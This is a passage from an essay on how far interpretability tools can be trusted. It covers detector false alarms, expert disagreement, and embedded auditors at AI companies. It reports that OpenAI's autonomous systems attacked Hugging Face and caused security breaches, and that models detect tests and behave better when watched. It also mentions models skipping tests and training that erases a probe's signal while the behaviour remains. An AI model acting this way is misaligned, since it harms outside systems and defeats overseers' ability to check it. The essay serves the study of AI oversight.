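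### False alarms when the problem is rare

A tool that does well in an auditing game may still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the conversations in which a model is deceiving someone and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, a million conversations include 100 deceptive ones, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. The share of its alarms that are right is

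99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

In Treutlein and colleagues' game, three of the five models were saboteurs. With that proportion, the same detector would be right in

(0.6 × 0.99) / (0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01) ≈ 99%

of its alarms. The detector is equally good in both cases, and only the frequency of the problem has changed.

The detector is still useful in the first case, because it reduces a million conversations to about 10,000 that need a closer look. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would reduce those to about 98 deceptive conversations and 100 harmless ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be right. But two tools that read the same activations may well make the same mistakes, and then the second adds little.

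### Nanda's argument about reliability

Amodei argues for interpretability on the grounds that behaviour is poor evidence about a deceptive model. Supporters add that internal processing would be harder for a model to fake than behaviour. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, used to accept this argument and now rejects it. He agrees that behaviour is poor evidence, but he thinks the argument's supporters demand a level of reliability from behavioural tests that interpretability can't offer either.

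Nanda's main difficulty, as with intervention experiments, is showing that something is absent. He would still worry if tools explained 99.9% of a model, because many small rules that each seem harmless could combine to have unexpected effects. In the introduction to an interview with him, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

Nanda's claim is about very high reliability against systems far more capable than people, and he says such forecasts are uncertain. He still wants to use interpretability alongside other imperfect safeguards, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning or testing it in staged situations that might tempt it to misbehave. As with the second detector, an extra safeguard is most useful if it fails in different cases from the others.

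Developers put much more effort into shaping what a chatbot says than into shaping its activations, so the activations may still be informative when the answers no longer are. But training a model against an interpretability tool's reading can make that reading unreliable, by removing the signal the tool detects without removing the behaviour.

### The pragmatic turn

Nanda's team used to try to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that it now starts from a safety problem and measures progress on a proxy task, a test with a clear result that stands in for the larger goal. Its main example is suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda (2025) stressed in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that simple steering had worked better for this than more complex methods.

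The team blames some of its slow progress on a lack of such tasks. It spent much of 2024 improving the balance in sparse autoencoders between accurate reconstruction and few active features, without knowing how much error was acceptable or what a better score would make possible. It learned more from practical tests, including the one on harmful requests in which a simple probe did better than the autoencoders. The team wants more researchers to work in the new way, though it doesn't call on everyone to abandon the more ambitious goal.

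One commenter on the announcement objects that researchers who must justify their work by its expected impact rarely make fundamental discoveries. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, so researchers who think such improvements can reduce the risk should generally favour them.

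*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more specifically that the new approach makes interpretability compete with prompting methods that require fewer resources. It predicts that only work that beats those methods will continue, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model. The post gives natural language autoencoders as an example of work that achieves neither aim, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be wrong.

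*AuditBench* is a competition of this kind, and prompting performed best. That is the relevant comparison for a developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model, but it is less relevant to someone who expects future models to conceal their aims too well for any prompt to expose them. A tool that performs worse than prompting today could still be worth developing for that purpose, but its supporters need another way to show that it is improving.

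## Who is qualified to judge: expertise and interest

Most people who read about these tools can't rerun the experiments, so they have to rely on someone else's judgement. Ideally that person could tell a sound experiment from a flawed one and would have no stake in whether the tools work. Few people in interpretability meet both conditions. Many of those with the most skill and access work for companies that sell language models or tools for inspecting them, while many people without such a stake have never trained a probe.

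### Choosing between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each side, what qualified people think of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

The arguments are hard for a novice to use because they rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which she can't check. For example, she can't check Cammarata's claim that no later neuron in InceptionV1 reads a certain combination of dog neurons. She can still notice whether one side answers the other's objections. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence, but warns that quick, smooth replies may only show skill at debating.

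Track records are more useful, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can derive. In Goldman's example, a novice who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still look at the sky on the day. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is a finding like the one about Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian, which led researchers to faulty examples in the training data. A reader can appreciate that success without knowing how the tool works.

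The number of experts on each side matters only if they reached their views separately. Suppose a novice gives a claim even odds, and a careful expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The expert's endorsement multiplies the odds by

0.8 / 0.2 = 4

and makes them 4 to 1. A second, equally careful expert who checks the claim independently raises them to 16 to 1. One who repeats whatever the first says leaves them at 4 to 1.

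The same arithmetic applies to people with an interest in the answer. Suppose an employee would endorse her firm's claims 95% of the time if they were true and 80% of the time if they were false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2, so a novice should largely discount it. But a novice should take her refusal to endorse a claim seriously, because it multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.2, or a quarter, the same as the careful outsider's refusal (0.2 / 0.8).

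To describe the skill a judge needs, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Contributory expertise is enough to do the science, and interactional expertise is enough to discuss it competently with the people who do. Neither requires a credential. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, sheep farmers in Cumbria knew things about grazing and the local land that government scientists needed to manage the fallout, but the scientists largely ignored the farmers. Collins and Evans regard these farmers as experts even though they had no formal qualifications.

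People with interactional expertise can understand a field's technical arguments well without being able to do its research. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in 2006 he and one of those physicists answered the same set of technical questions. Nine researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins's were. He could follow an argument about a detector without being able to build one because he had spent years talking with the people who build them. Most commentators on interpretability have spent far less time talking with its researchers.

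### The reception of Cammarata's essay

Cammarata's essay, published on 15 October 2026, put many readers in the position of Goldman's novice. Cammarata called it an informal essay and a "working hypothesis", and described his estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job as a rough pointer. A day later, Gao Yunyi (2026) wrote about it for the Chinese technology site Leiphone under a headline saying that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. The 99% figure in the essay describes the last layer of a retrained image model.

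Some of the praise was just as strong. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Another researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

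The same article quoted three specialists who were much less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Manzon (2026) adds in the *International Business Times* that Nanda thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

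Cammarata accepted part of this. He told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken his claims too far and that his good news had limits and was not a full solution. He also said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% look like flat contradictions, but they may measure different things. A toy network with 1,000 neurons has

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

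pairs of neurons. A team that had described 900 of the neurons and worked out how 40 of the pairs interact would understand 90% of the neurons and about 0.008% of the pairs. This isn't how Hilton reached his figure, and a real model's workings involve more than pairs. But it shows that a novice can't weigh one percentage against the other without asking what each is a percentage of. Amodei's estimate of at most three per cent has yet another denominator, the number of concepts that a model might contain.

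Potts, Hilton and Nanda have all done interpretability research, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the disagreement. Hilton and Cammarata wrote a paper together in 2020, *Understanding RL Vision*, about the insides of a network that plays a video game. The disagreement seems to be mainly about what would count as understanding a model. Hilton's organisation looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, and by that standard a good label for a neuron is only a small start.

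Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *AI's black box may not be so black after all* on 6 November that South African experts considered the findings unverified. This was the most cautious verdict, and it was easy to defend because outside experts had only the essay to judge until its technical companion appeared four days later.

### Who gains from the answer

Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, has an obvious interest in persuading people that models can be understood, because its techniques are easier to sell when that looks achievable. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's founder and chief executive, Eric Ho, describes a business built on techniques to "understand, audit and edit" neural networks.

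That interest doesn't favour neurons over other units, though. In the same interview, which predates the essay, Ho discussed breakthroughs in resolving superposition with sparse autoencoders. Cammarata's essay argues that researchers need neither the theory of superposition nor the autoencoders. A reader could conclude that Goodfire let a researcher undercut work it had promoted, or that the company stayed optimistic and changed only its reason. Both interpretations fit what happened, so knowing about the interest doesn't settle whether the essay is right.

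Companies other than Goodfire also have a stake. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to find out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* that Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in that period. Its newsletter *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during these talks, which covered a possible acquisition or partnership. Goodfire's existing backers include Anthropic.

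Two of the essay's most quoted admirers, Altman and the OpenAI researcher, work for a company that considered buying Goodfire, the author's employer. It isn't obvious which way this would bias them. A buyer who praises a company in public risks raising its price. But the head of a company whose systems have just caused security breaches benefits if people believe that someone will soon be able to look inside those systems. Altman may also have been interested in buying Goodfire because he already admired the research. A novice can't tell which of these explanations is right, so the safest course is to give the praise little weight.

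The sceptics have stakes too, though smaller ones. Potts co-wrote *AxBench*, the benchmark on which autoencoders did badly, and has helped develop a rival method that finds concepts by intervening on activations. Nanda's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering ten months before the essay appeared, and would look hasty if that goal turned out to be much closer than the team thought. Hilton's research programme is based on the assumption that present methods leave almost everything unexplained. These stakes are not improper, because people who have spent years on a question usually favour one answer, and excluding everyone with a stake would rule out nearly everyone who can understand the papers.

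Goldman's point about independence is more useful for judging the follow-up work. Tigges and colleagues provide much more evidence than the essay did, and they set out what would have counted against their claims, such as neurons that no short description could cover. But all five authors work at Goodfire, and Cammarata is one of them, so their paper adds data but not independent confirmation. Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view of single neurons with a different tool at a different company, which is better corroboration, even though Anthropic has invested in Goodfire.

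The replication across 23 models is by inneratom-ai, who posts under that pseudonym on a web forum. This author would rank last by the usual signs of authority, but the measurements used open models, so a sceptic with enough computing power can repeat them. Like the Cumbrian farmers, the author has a claim to be heard because they know something relevant. Sceptics can't run the same check on the models that matter most commercially. testingthewaters regrets that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with unpublished designs.

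### The argument that only practitioners can judge

Practitioners sometimes answer criticism by saying that outsiders don't know the tools well enough, and there is a good case for this. In the early 1970s, Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. Instructions had been published, but none of the laboratories got a laser working from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built the laser. Part of what the builders knew was tacit, meaning they could use it without having written it down, and sometimes without noticing they had it.

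Interpretability has its own tacit knowledge, much of it about how experiments go wrong. In Basu and colleagues' medical study, changing autoencoder features had no effect at all, and it takes experience to suspect the code when that happens. It also takes experience to check a set of prompts for stray question marks, as the DeepMind team did. A reader who has never used such tools would probably have missed both problems.

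Outsiders also tend to criticise old methods, because new results take time to reach them. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of failures, for example, predates natural language autoencoders. Critics can fairly be faulted for this when they conclude that current tools fail because older ones did, but less so when their objection applies to any tool that describes a model briefly, as Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from compression does.

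Practitioners have also corrected outsiders who were far too optimistic. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK parliament, that "recent advancements" had "resolved" the problem of black-box AI. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book that argues against building superhuman AI, reports that researchers at the leading laboratories publicly rejected this. The firm had a financial interest in lighter regulation and no evident skill in interpretability. The researchers had that skill and rejected a claim that would have suited their employers. By the arithmetic above, a novice should trust this kind of expert statement most.

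These cases support a more limited role for expertise than practitioners want. Tacit knowledge helps people find faults, but outsiders can often recognize a fault once someone has pointed it out. A reader who has never trained an autoencoder can understand that a detector may be responding to question marks. Because readers depend on practitioners to look for such faults and publish what they find, it is better to have several independent groups of practitioners, but outsiders need not keep quiet.

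Practitioners can also share an error, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence than it seems. Cammarata says that he and much of the field misread the examples that made superposition persuasive. He now thinks that the famous neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape found in both. He also says that the basic idea of his alternative, recursive generalization, appeared in 2021 in a section of *Multimodal Neurons* that everyone, including him, forgot. If he is right, hundreds of researchers built on a mistake that began with one circuit, and their agreement added little evidence because, like Goldman's second expert, they were repeating what someone else had said.

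An insider found this mistake, if it is one, which counts in the practitioners' favour. But he needed about seven years, better tools and a retrained network. If he is wrong, one of the people who know these neurons best has now misread them. Either way, long experience with a network didn't prevent someone from seriously misreading it.

Sparse autoencoders are a second example. In August 2024, Potts warned publicly that the field was converging on them too soon, without a record of practical successes to justify neglecting the alternatives. He worked on one of those alternatives, so others had reason to check his claim and could have attributed it to rivalry. Rejecting it for that reason would have been a mistake, because comparisons with simple probes in 2025 supported him. Some of the researchers who ran those comparisons had hoped for the opposite result, so their evidence is hard to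 dismiss as biased.

Several of interpretability's best controls came from other fields. The correction for multiple comparisons is ordinary statistics, and the dead salmon came from brain imaging. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who both have backgrounds in neuroscience, added another warning in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated an old computer chip that ran three video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing some of them stopped *Donkey Kong* from starting but didn't affect the other two games. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have concluded that those transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*. The error was easy to recognize because engineers already knew how the chip worked, and that each transistor performs a simple operation that isn't specific to any game.

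People who study language models have no circuit diagram to check their conclusions against, but they can ask whether their method would reach correct conclusions about a system that engineers understand completely. Asking this takes knowledge of experimental design, which statisticians and psychologists may have more of than the people who built the tool. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against judging explanations by how convincing they look also supports treating people in other fields as qualified judges, because they know how to design tests too.

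How much a judge needs to know depends on the question. Only someone who has trained transcoders can decide whether a team trained its transcoder properly. A competent scientist from another field can decide whether the team ran a control. A careful reader can compare the wording of a conclusion with the experiment behind it, as Joshi and colleagues did in their pilot study.

### What a decoded word licenses

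Wording causes the most trouble when it is about minds. Anthropic says it turns "Claude's thoughts into text", and one of its system cards describes a model as "aware" that its actions are transgressive. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, written for general readers, calls mechanistic interpretability the science of "reading an AI's mind". Journalists covering Cammarata's essay often put "think" in quotation marks, which show that the word is metaphorical but not to what extent.

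Philosophers distinguish the content of a mental state from the attitude a person takes toward that content. Someone can believe, fear or imagine that the train is late, and the content is the same in each case. Suppose the J-lens lists "Lyon" while a model processes "Bob thinks the capital of France is Lyon". The word might reflect the model's own answer, its record of Bob's opinion or a mistake it is about to correct. The list would look the same in all three cases, so a decoded word supports at most a claim about content rather than attitude.

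When a natural language autoencoder writes that the model "believes" something, it attributes an attitude to the model. The word "believes" belongs to the characterising part of the description, which Šekrst and Geld argue can be wrong even when the reconstruction is good. Their objection to the phrase "Claude's thoughts" is therefore about more than modest language, because nobody has tested whether the model has the attitude that the phrase attributes to it.

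Two other philosophers, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that a pattern in the activations counts as a belief only if it is accurate on the whole, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. Suppose a probe for truth gives a probability of 0.9 to "it is raining in Paris" and 0.8 to "it is not raining in Paris". The probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 1.7 instead of 1, so the probe isn't detecting a belief about the rain. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that probes meant to detect what a model takes to be true could fail on basic cases such as negated sentences.

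Even sound experiments can produce results that the word "believes" doesn't fit. In the experiment that swapped Spanish for French, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the passage French but went on writing in Spanish. The model believed the passage was in French if we judge by its report, but not if we judge by how it continued. People can be divided in similar ways, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that in such in-between cases neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" is simply true. Further measurement wouldn't help here because the dispute is about the word, so readers learn more from a list of what the model did after the swap than from either description.

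Daniel Dennett offers the best defence of using mental words for machines. He argues that we are justified in saying a system believes or wants something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He describes a programmer who said that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was accurate and useful to an opponent, although the program's code contained no such rule. His view supports engineers who say that a model "planned" to end a line with "rabbit", since "planned" summarises a prediction they tested.

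Dennett's example poses a problem for finding beliefs by decoding. If a chess program can think that its queen should come out early without storing that thought anywhere, then a tool that looks for the stored thought will find nothing, even though it is right to say the program thinks this.

"Thought" can also suggest experience, which is a separate question. Ned Block distinguishes access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it is like to be in the state. Anthropic's experiments with the J-space concern access. They are evidence about experience only if the global workspace theory, or something like it, is a correct theory of experience. Neuroscientists and philosophers still disagree about that, and skill with the J-lens doesn't help settle it.

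### Who should choose the words

The choice of words can affect who gets the blame when something goes wrong. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (*MIT Technology Review*), Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, object to the phrase "rogue model". They regard that summer's hacking incidents as security failures and say the phrase shifts responsibility from the company to its product. A system card that describes a model as aware of its own transgressions could have the same effect, by presenting the model as the wrongdoer. But such a description can also increase the company's responsibility, because a developer that claims to read its model's awareness of wrongdoing will find it harder to say afterwards that nobody could have known.

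Engineers can say which activation they decoded and what happened when they changed it, but they have no special authority over what "aware" means. Philosophers can work out what conditions a model must meet for the word to apply, as Herrmann and Levinstein do for "believes". They seldom have the access to test whether a particular model meets those conditions.

Cognitive scientists have long tested minds that can't explain themselves, including those of infants and animals. In Berlin in 1904, a commission whose animal experts included a circus manager and a zoo director examined Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. The experts looked for deliberate signals, and the commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people question the horse without knowing the answers, so they couldn't signal them, deliberately or not. Hans failed, because he had been responding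 to small, unintended movements by the questioner.

A similar approach might help with language models. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do, and how researchers could measure machine cognition better. To test the claim that a model is aware of breaking a rule, a researcher could compare two cases in which the model takes the same action but a rule forbids it in only one. If the tool indicates awareness in both, it may be detecting the action itself or words commonly used about rule-breaking. The claim is much stronger if the tool indicates awareness only when the rule applies, and removing the representation it detected changes how often the model takes the forbidden action. This experiment requires a psychologist's habits to design and an engineer's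 access to run, and a philosopher may still object to calling the result awareness.

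## What outsiders can check for themselves

To test a claim about a model's internals, a critic needs the model's weights, or at least a way to record and change its activations. She also needs the prompts and the tool behind the finding, or enough detail to rebuild them, as well as computing power and time. If the claim is about where a behaviour came from, she needs the training data too.

For a small model, the computing power is modest. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one good graphics card. Recording activations takes more space. Each is a list of 4,096 numbers, so a million tokens at one layer take up

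1,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.2 gigabytes

and all 32 layers take up about 262 gigabytes.

Natural language autoencoders take far more compute. Anthropic says that training one requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the language model, and that the autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. At 300 tokens per description, describing one activation for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens. Anthropic calls this impractical for long transcripts.

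### Open and closed models

Outsiders can download the weights of models such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so a critic of findings about those models usually has to try the method on a different model.

| Finding | Model | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Most neurons have one main function (Cammarata; Tigges and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Repeat it on the same models |
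| Simple methods detect concepts better than sparse autoencoders (Smith and colleagues; Wu and colleagues) | Gemma 2 | Repeat it on the same models |
| Prompting tools are best at exposing planted behaviours (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | Repeat it while Anthropic still sells access to the auditing model |
| The model plans rhymes and reasons through Texas (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Try the method on an open model |
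| Swapping one concept changes many answers (the J-lens study) | Three Claude 4.5 models | Try the method on an open model |
| The model detects tests without mentioning it (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Change the prompts and watch the behaviour |

Outsiders can test a method on an open model, but that doesn't test the original claim about Claude. For example, unsupported claims became more common as Lek and colleagues trained their autoencoders, but not as Anthropic trained its own. Outsiders can't settle why, because they can examine Lek and colleagues' models but not Anthropic's.

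An outsider can test part of a claim about a closed model, because an explanation of behaviour usually predicts how the model's output will change with the prompt. If Opus 4.6 behaves well partly because it detects that it is being tested, it should behave worse when the same test looks more realistic, which any customer can check. Worse behaviour would fit the explanation, but it wouldn't show that the activations Anthropic described were the cause.

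To trace a behaviour to its origin, outsiders need a model's training data as well as its weights. Anthropic had the training data for Opus 4.6, so it could explain why the model answered English questions in Russian. Outsiders can do similar work on the few models whose developers publish both. Ai2, a non-profit institute, releases its models along with their training materials. In September 2026, it described how Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire could then test targeted fixes.

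### Released tools and repeated experiments

When Anthropic published its natural language autoencoders in May 2026, it also released the training code and trained autoencoders for several open models. Readers who can't program can try them on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of open models. Researchers can study models too big for their university's machines through the National Deep Inference Fabric, which the US National Science Foundation funds and Northeastern University leads. It runs large open models on shared computers. Researchers write an experiment with the NNsight code library, send it over the internet and get back the activations or the altered output.

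Releasing the autoencoders led to tests that were harder on them than Anthropic's own. Dingeto found that the descriptions convey a text's general subject better than its details, and so did Lek and colleagues. The J-lens also works on models other than Claude. Shone and Dunlap used it on Llama, and the reviewer Anthropic commissioned repeated the concept swaps on Qwen 3.6 27B but got less clear-cut results.

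A replication by inneratom-ai on 23 open models similarly tested Goodfire's claim that a prediction needs few neurons. All these checks, none of which needed a company's permission, reproduced the basic effect but weakened the case for its broader interpretation.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Outsiders can also study a closed model on the developer's premises, if the developer lets them. Interest in such embedded assessors grew in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic said it would set up a similar programme.

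Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Sizov (2026) describes the terms in an article for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic gives six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, and encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may describe these redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified.

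A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. One is Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers.

| Assessor | Main subject at OpenAI | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
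| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, no payment, no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, publishes as the work progresses |

OpenAI can redact confidential information from all four organisations' publications and request delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a weakness that an attacker could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that a monitoring method doesn't work, since other developers may be relying on the same method.

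The agreements protect the assessors in some ways. Apollo says, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls this right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises a public record of the access it requested but didn't get. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

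These programmes may do little to settle disputes about interpretability, because most of them are about models' behaviour. Transluce gets models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and may use some of its own tools, but its terms don't mention activations. METR can generate text with checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in training, but doing so doesn't require reading anything inside the model. Sizov's account of METR's terms at Anthropic doesn't mention activations either, though METR could presumably use any interpretability tools that Anthropic's risk assessors have.

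Goodfire is the only assessor assigned to "analyze model internals". It will use its own commercial platform, and its findings are meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't much of a check on whether interpretability works, because a poor result would count against Goodfire's own product.

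NPR's sources criticise the OpenAI programme more generally. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, wrote that embedded auditing won't achieve its aims if auditors are "hired to do a specific job". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

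### What a redacted report can prove

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, shows how much redaction can remove. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the categories it had announced in October. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

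Redactions aren't always this heavy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said it had noted every redaction by the companies that was important to its conclusions.

The November assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it didn't test any interpretability claim. Readers of a similar report on a model's activations would also have to rely on METR's word that the evidence supports the conclusion, and weigh it as Goldman's novice weighs an expert's endorsement. METR's endorsement is worth more than the developer's, but it doesn't give readers a test they can repeat. Interpretability findings may be especially hard to publish in full, because describing a circuit can reveal details of the architecture, which Anthropic can redact.

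### The case for access to internals

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument that auditors need access to a model's internals. An auditor who can only send prompts has to guess which ones will expose a problem, while an auditor with the weights can search for failures directly by calculating how small changes to an input or an activation would affect the output. Having the weights also lets an auditor train the model a little further to find out whether a dangerous ability is merely suppressed, and test an explanation of the model's behavior by changing its internal state, which prompting alone doesn't allow. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code and internal test results, which help them decide where to look.

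Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo also lists evaluation awareness among the limits of such tests.

Results from auditing games support only part of this case, since prompting tools did best in *AuditBench*. Two of those tools, text completion and prefilling, need more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window provides, so the results still favour giving auditors more access than customers get. For now, the strongest reasons to give auditors the weights are that they can use them to search for failures and to train the model further, neither of which requires interpreting the model's internal state.

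Developers have serious reasons to refuse outsiders access. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and train away its refusals, and the developer can't take the copy back. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Activations can also expose users. Li and colleagues trained a model to recover the input text from activations, so activations from real conversations need as much protection as the conversations themselves.

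These objections mostly concern handing over the weights, and an auditor can work without a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest secure sites, legal agreements and interfaces that let auditors run experiments on weights they can't download. The National Deep Inference Fabric already works this way for open models. A developer could offer the same for a closed model, with limits on what information auditors can take away. The trade secrecy objection is harder to address, because sometimes the finding itself is a trade secret.

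Access alone doesn't guarantee a good test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### An explanation that a sceptic could check

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that assessors then try to verify or falsify them. The same approach would suit explanations of a model's behaviour. Suppose a company says that its model skips tests in coding tasks because it represents the user as in a hurry. Nobody could disprove this claim as stated, because a failed experiment might only mean that the representation was somewhere else in the model.

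The company could make the claim checkable by committing to a prediction before anyone runs the test. It might predict that removing a particular direction at layer 40 will cut the rate of skipped tests from 30% to below 15%, and that removing a random direction of the same size will change the rate by less than three percentage points. It would publish the direction, the layer and how it counts skipped tests. If the rate fell only to 25%, the company couldn't switch to layer 38 and report a success. This would test what the representation does. Checking whether "in a hurry" is the right description would take a further test, such as whether the direction becomes active when a deadline appears in the prompt.

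The prompts should be new to the company, not ones it used while developing the explanation. Ideally the sceptic would write them and keep them secret until the company had committed itself. She wouldn't need the weights, because an embedded assessor could run the experiment for her and publish the totals, which reveal much less about the model than its activations would.

The explanation also has to beat a baseline. For claims about what caused a behaviour, the obvious one is a reader who has only the transcript. Suppose both predict, for 200 new prompts, whether a certain edit will change the model's behaviour. The reader with the explanation gets 150 right and the reader without it gets 146. They disagree on 24 prompts, of which the first is right on 14 and the second on 10. If the explanation added nothing, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the typical gap between the two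 counts would be about

√24 ≈ 4.9

The actual gap is 4, so the explanation has not shown any advantage. With five times as many prompts and the same proportions, the gap would be 20 and the typical chance gap about 11. That would be suggestive, but a little short of the usual standard, which is a gap twice the typical chance gap.

Finally, the company should report how many explanations it tried and how many failed. Twelve successes in fifteen attempts are stronger evidence for a method than twelve in three hundred. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they estimated how often their graphs were informative.

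Researchers already follow parts of this procedure. For example, Ameisen and colleagues fixed their labels in advance, and Arora and colleagues tested their circuits on new sentences. Combining these practices would take little extra work, though researchers doing exploratory studies should be free to ignore them until they have a definite claim to make.

### Models built to be interpretable

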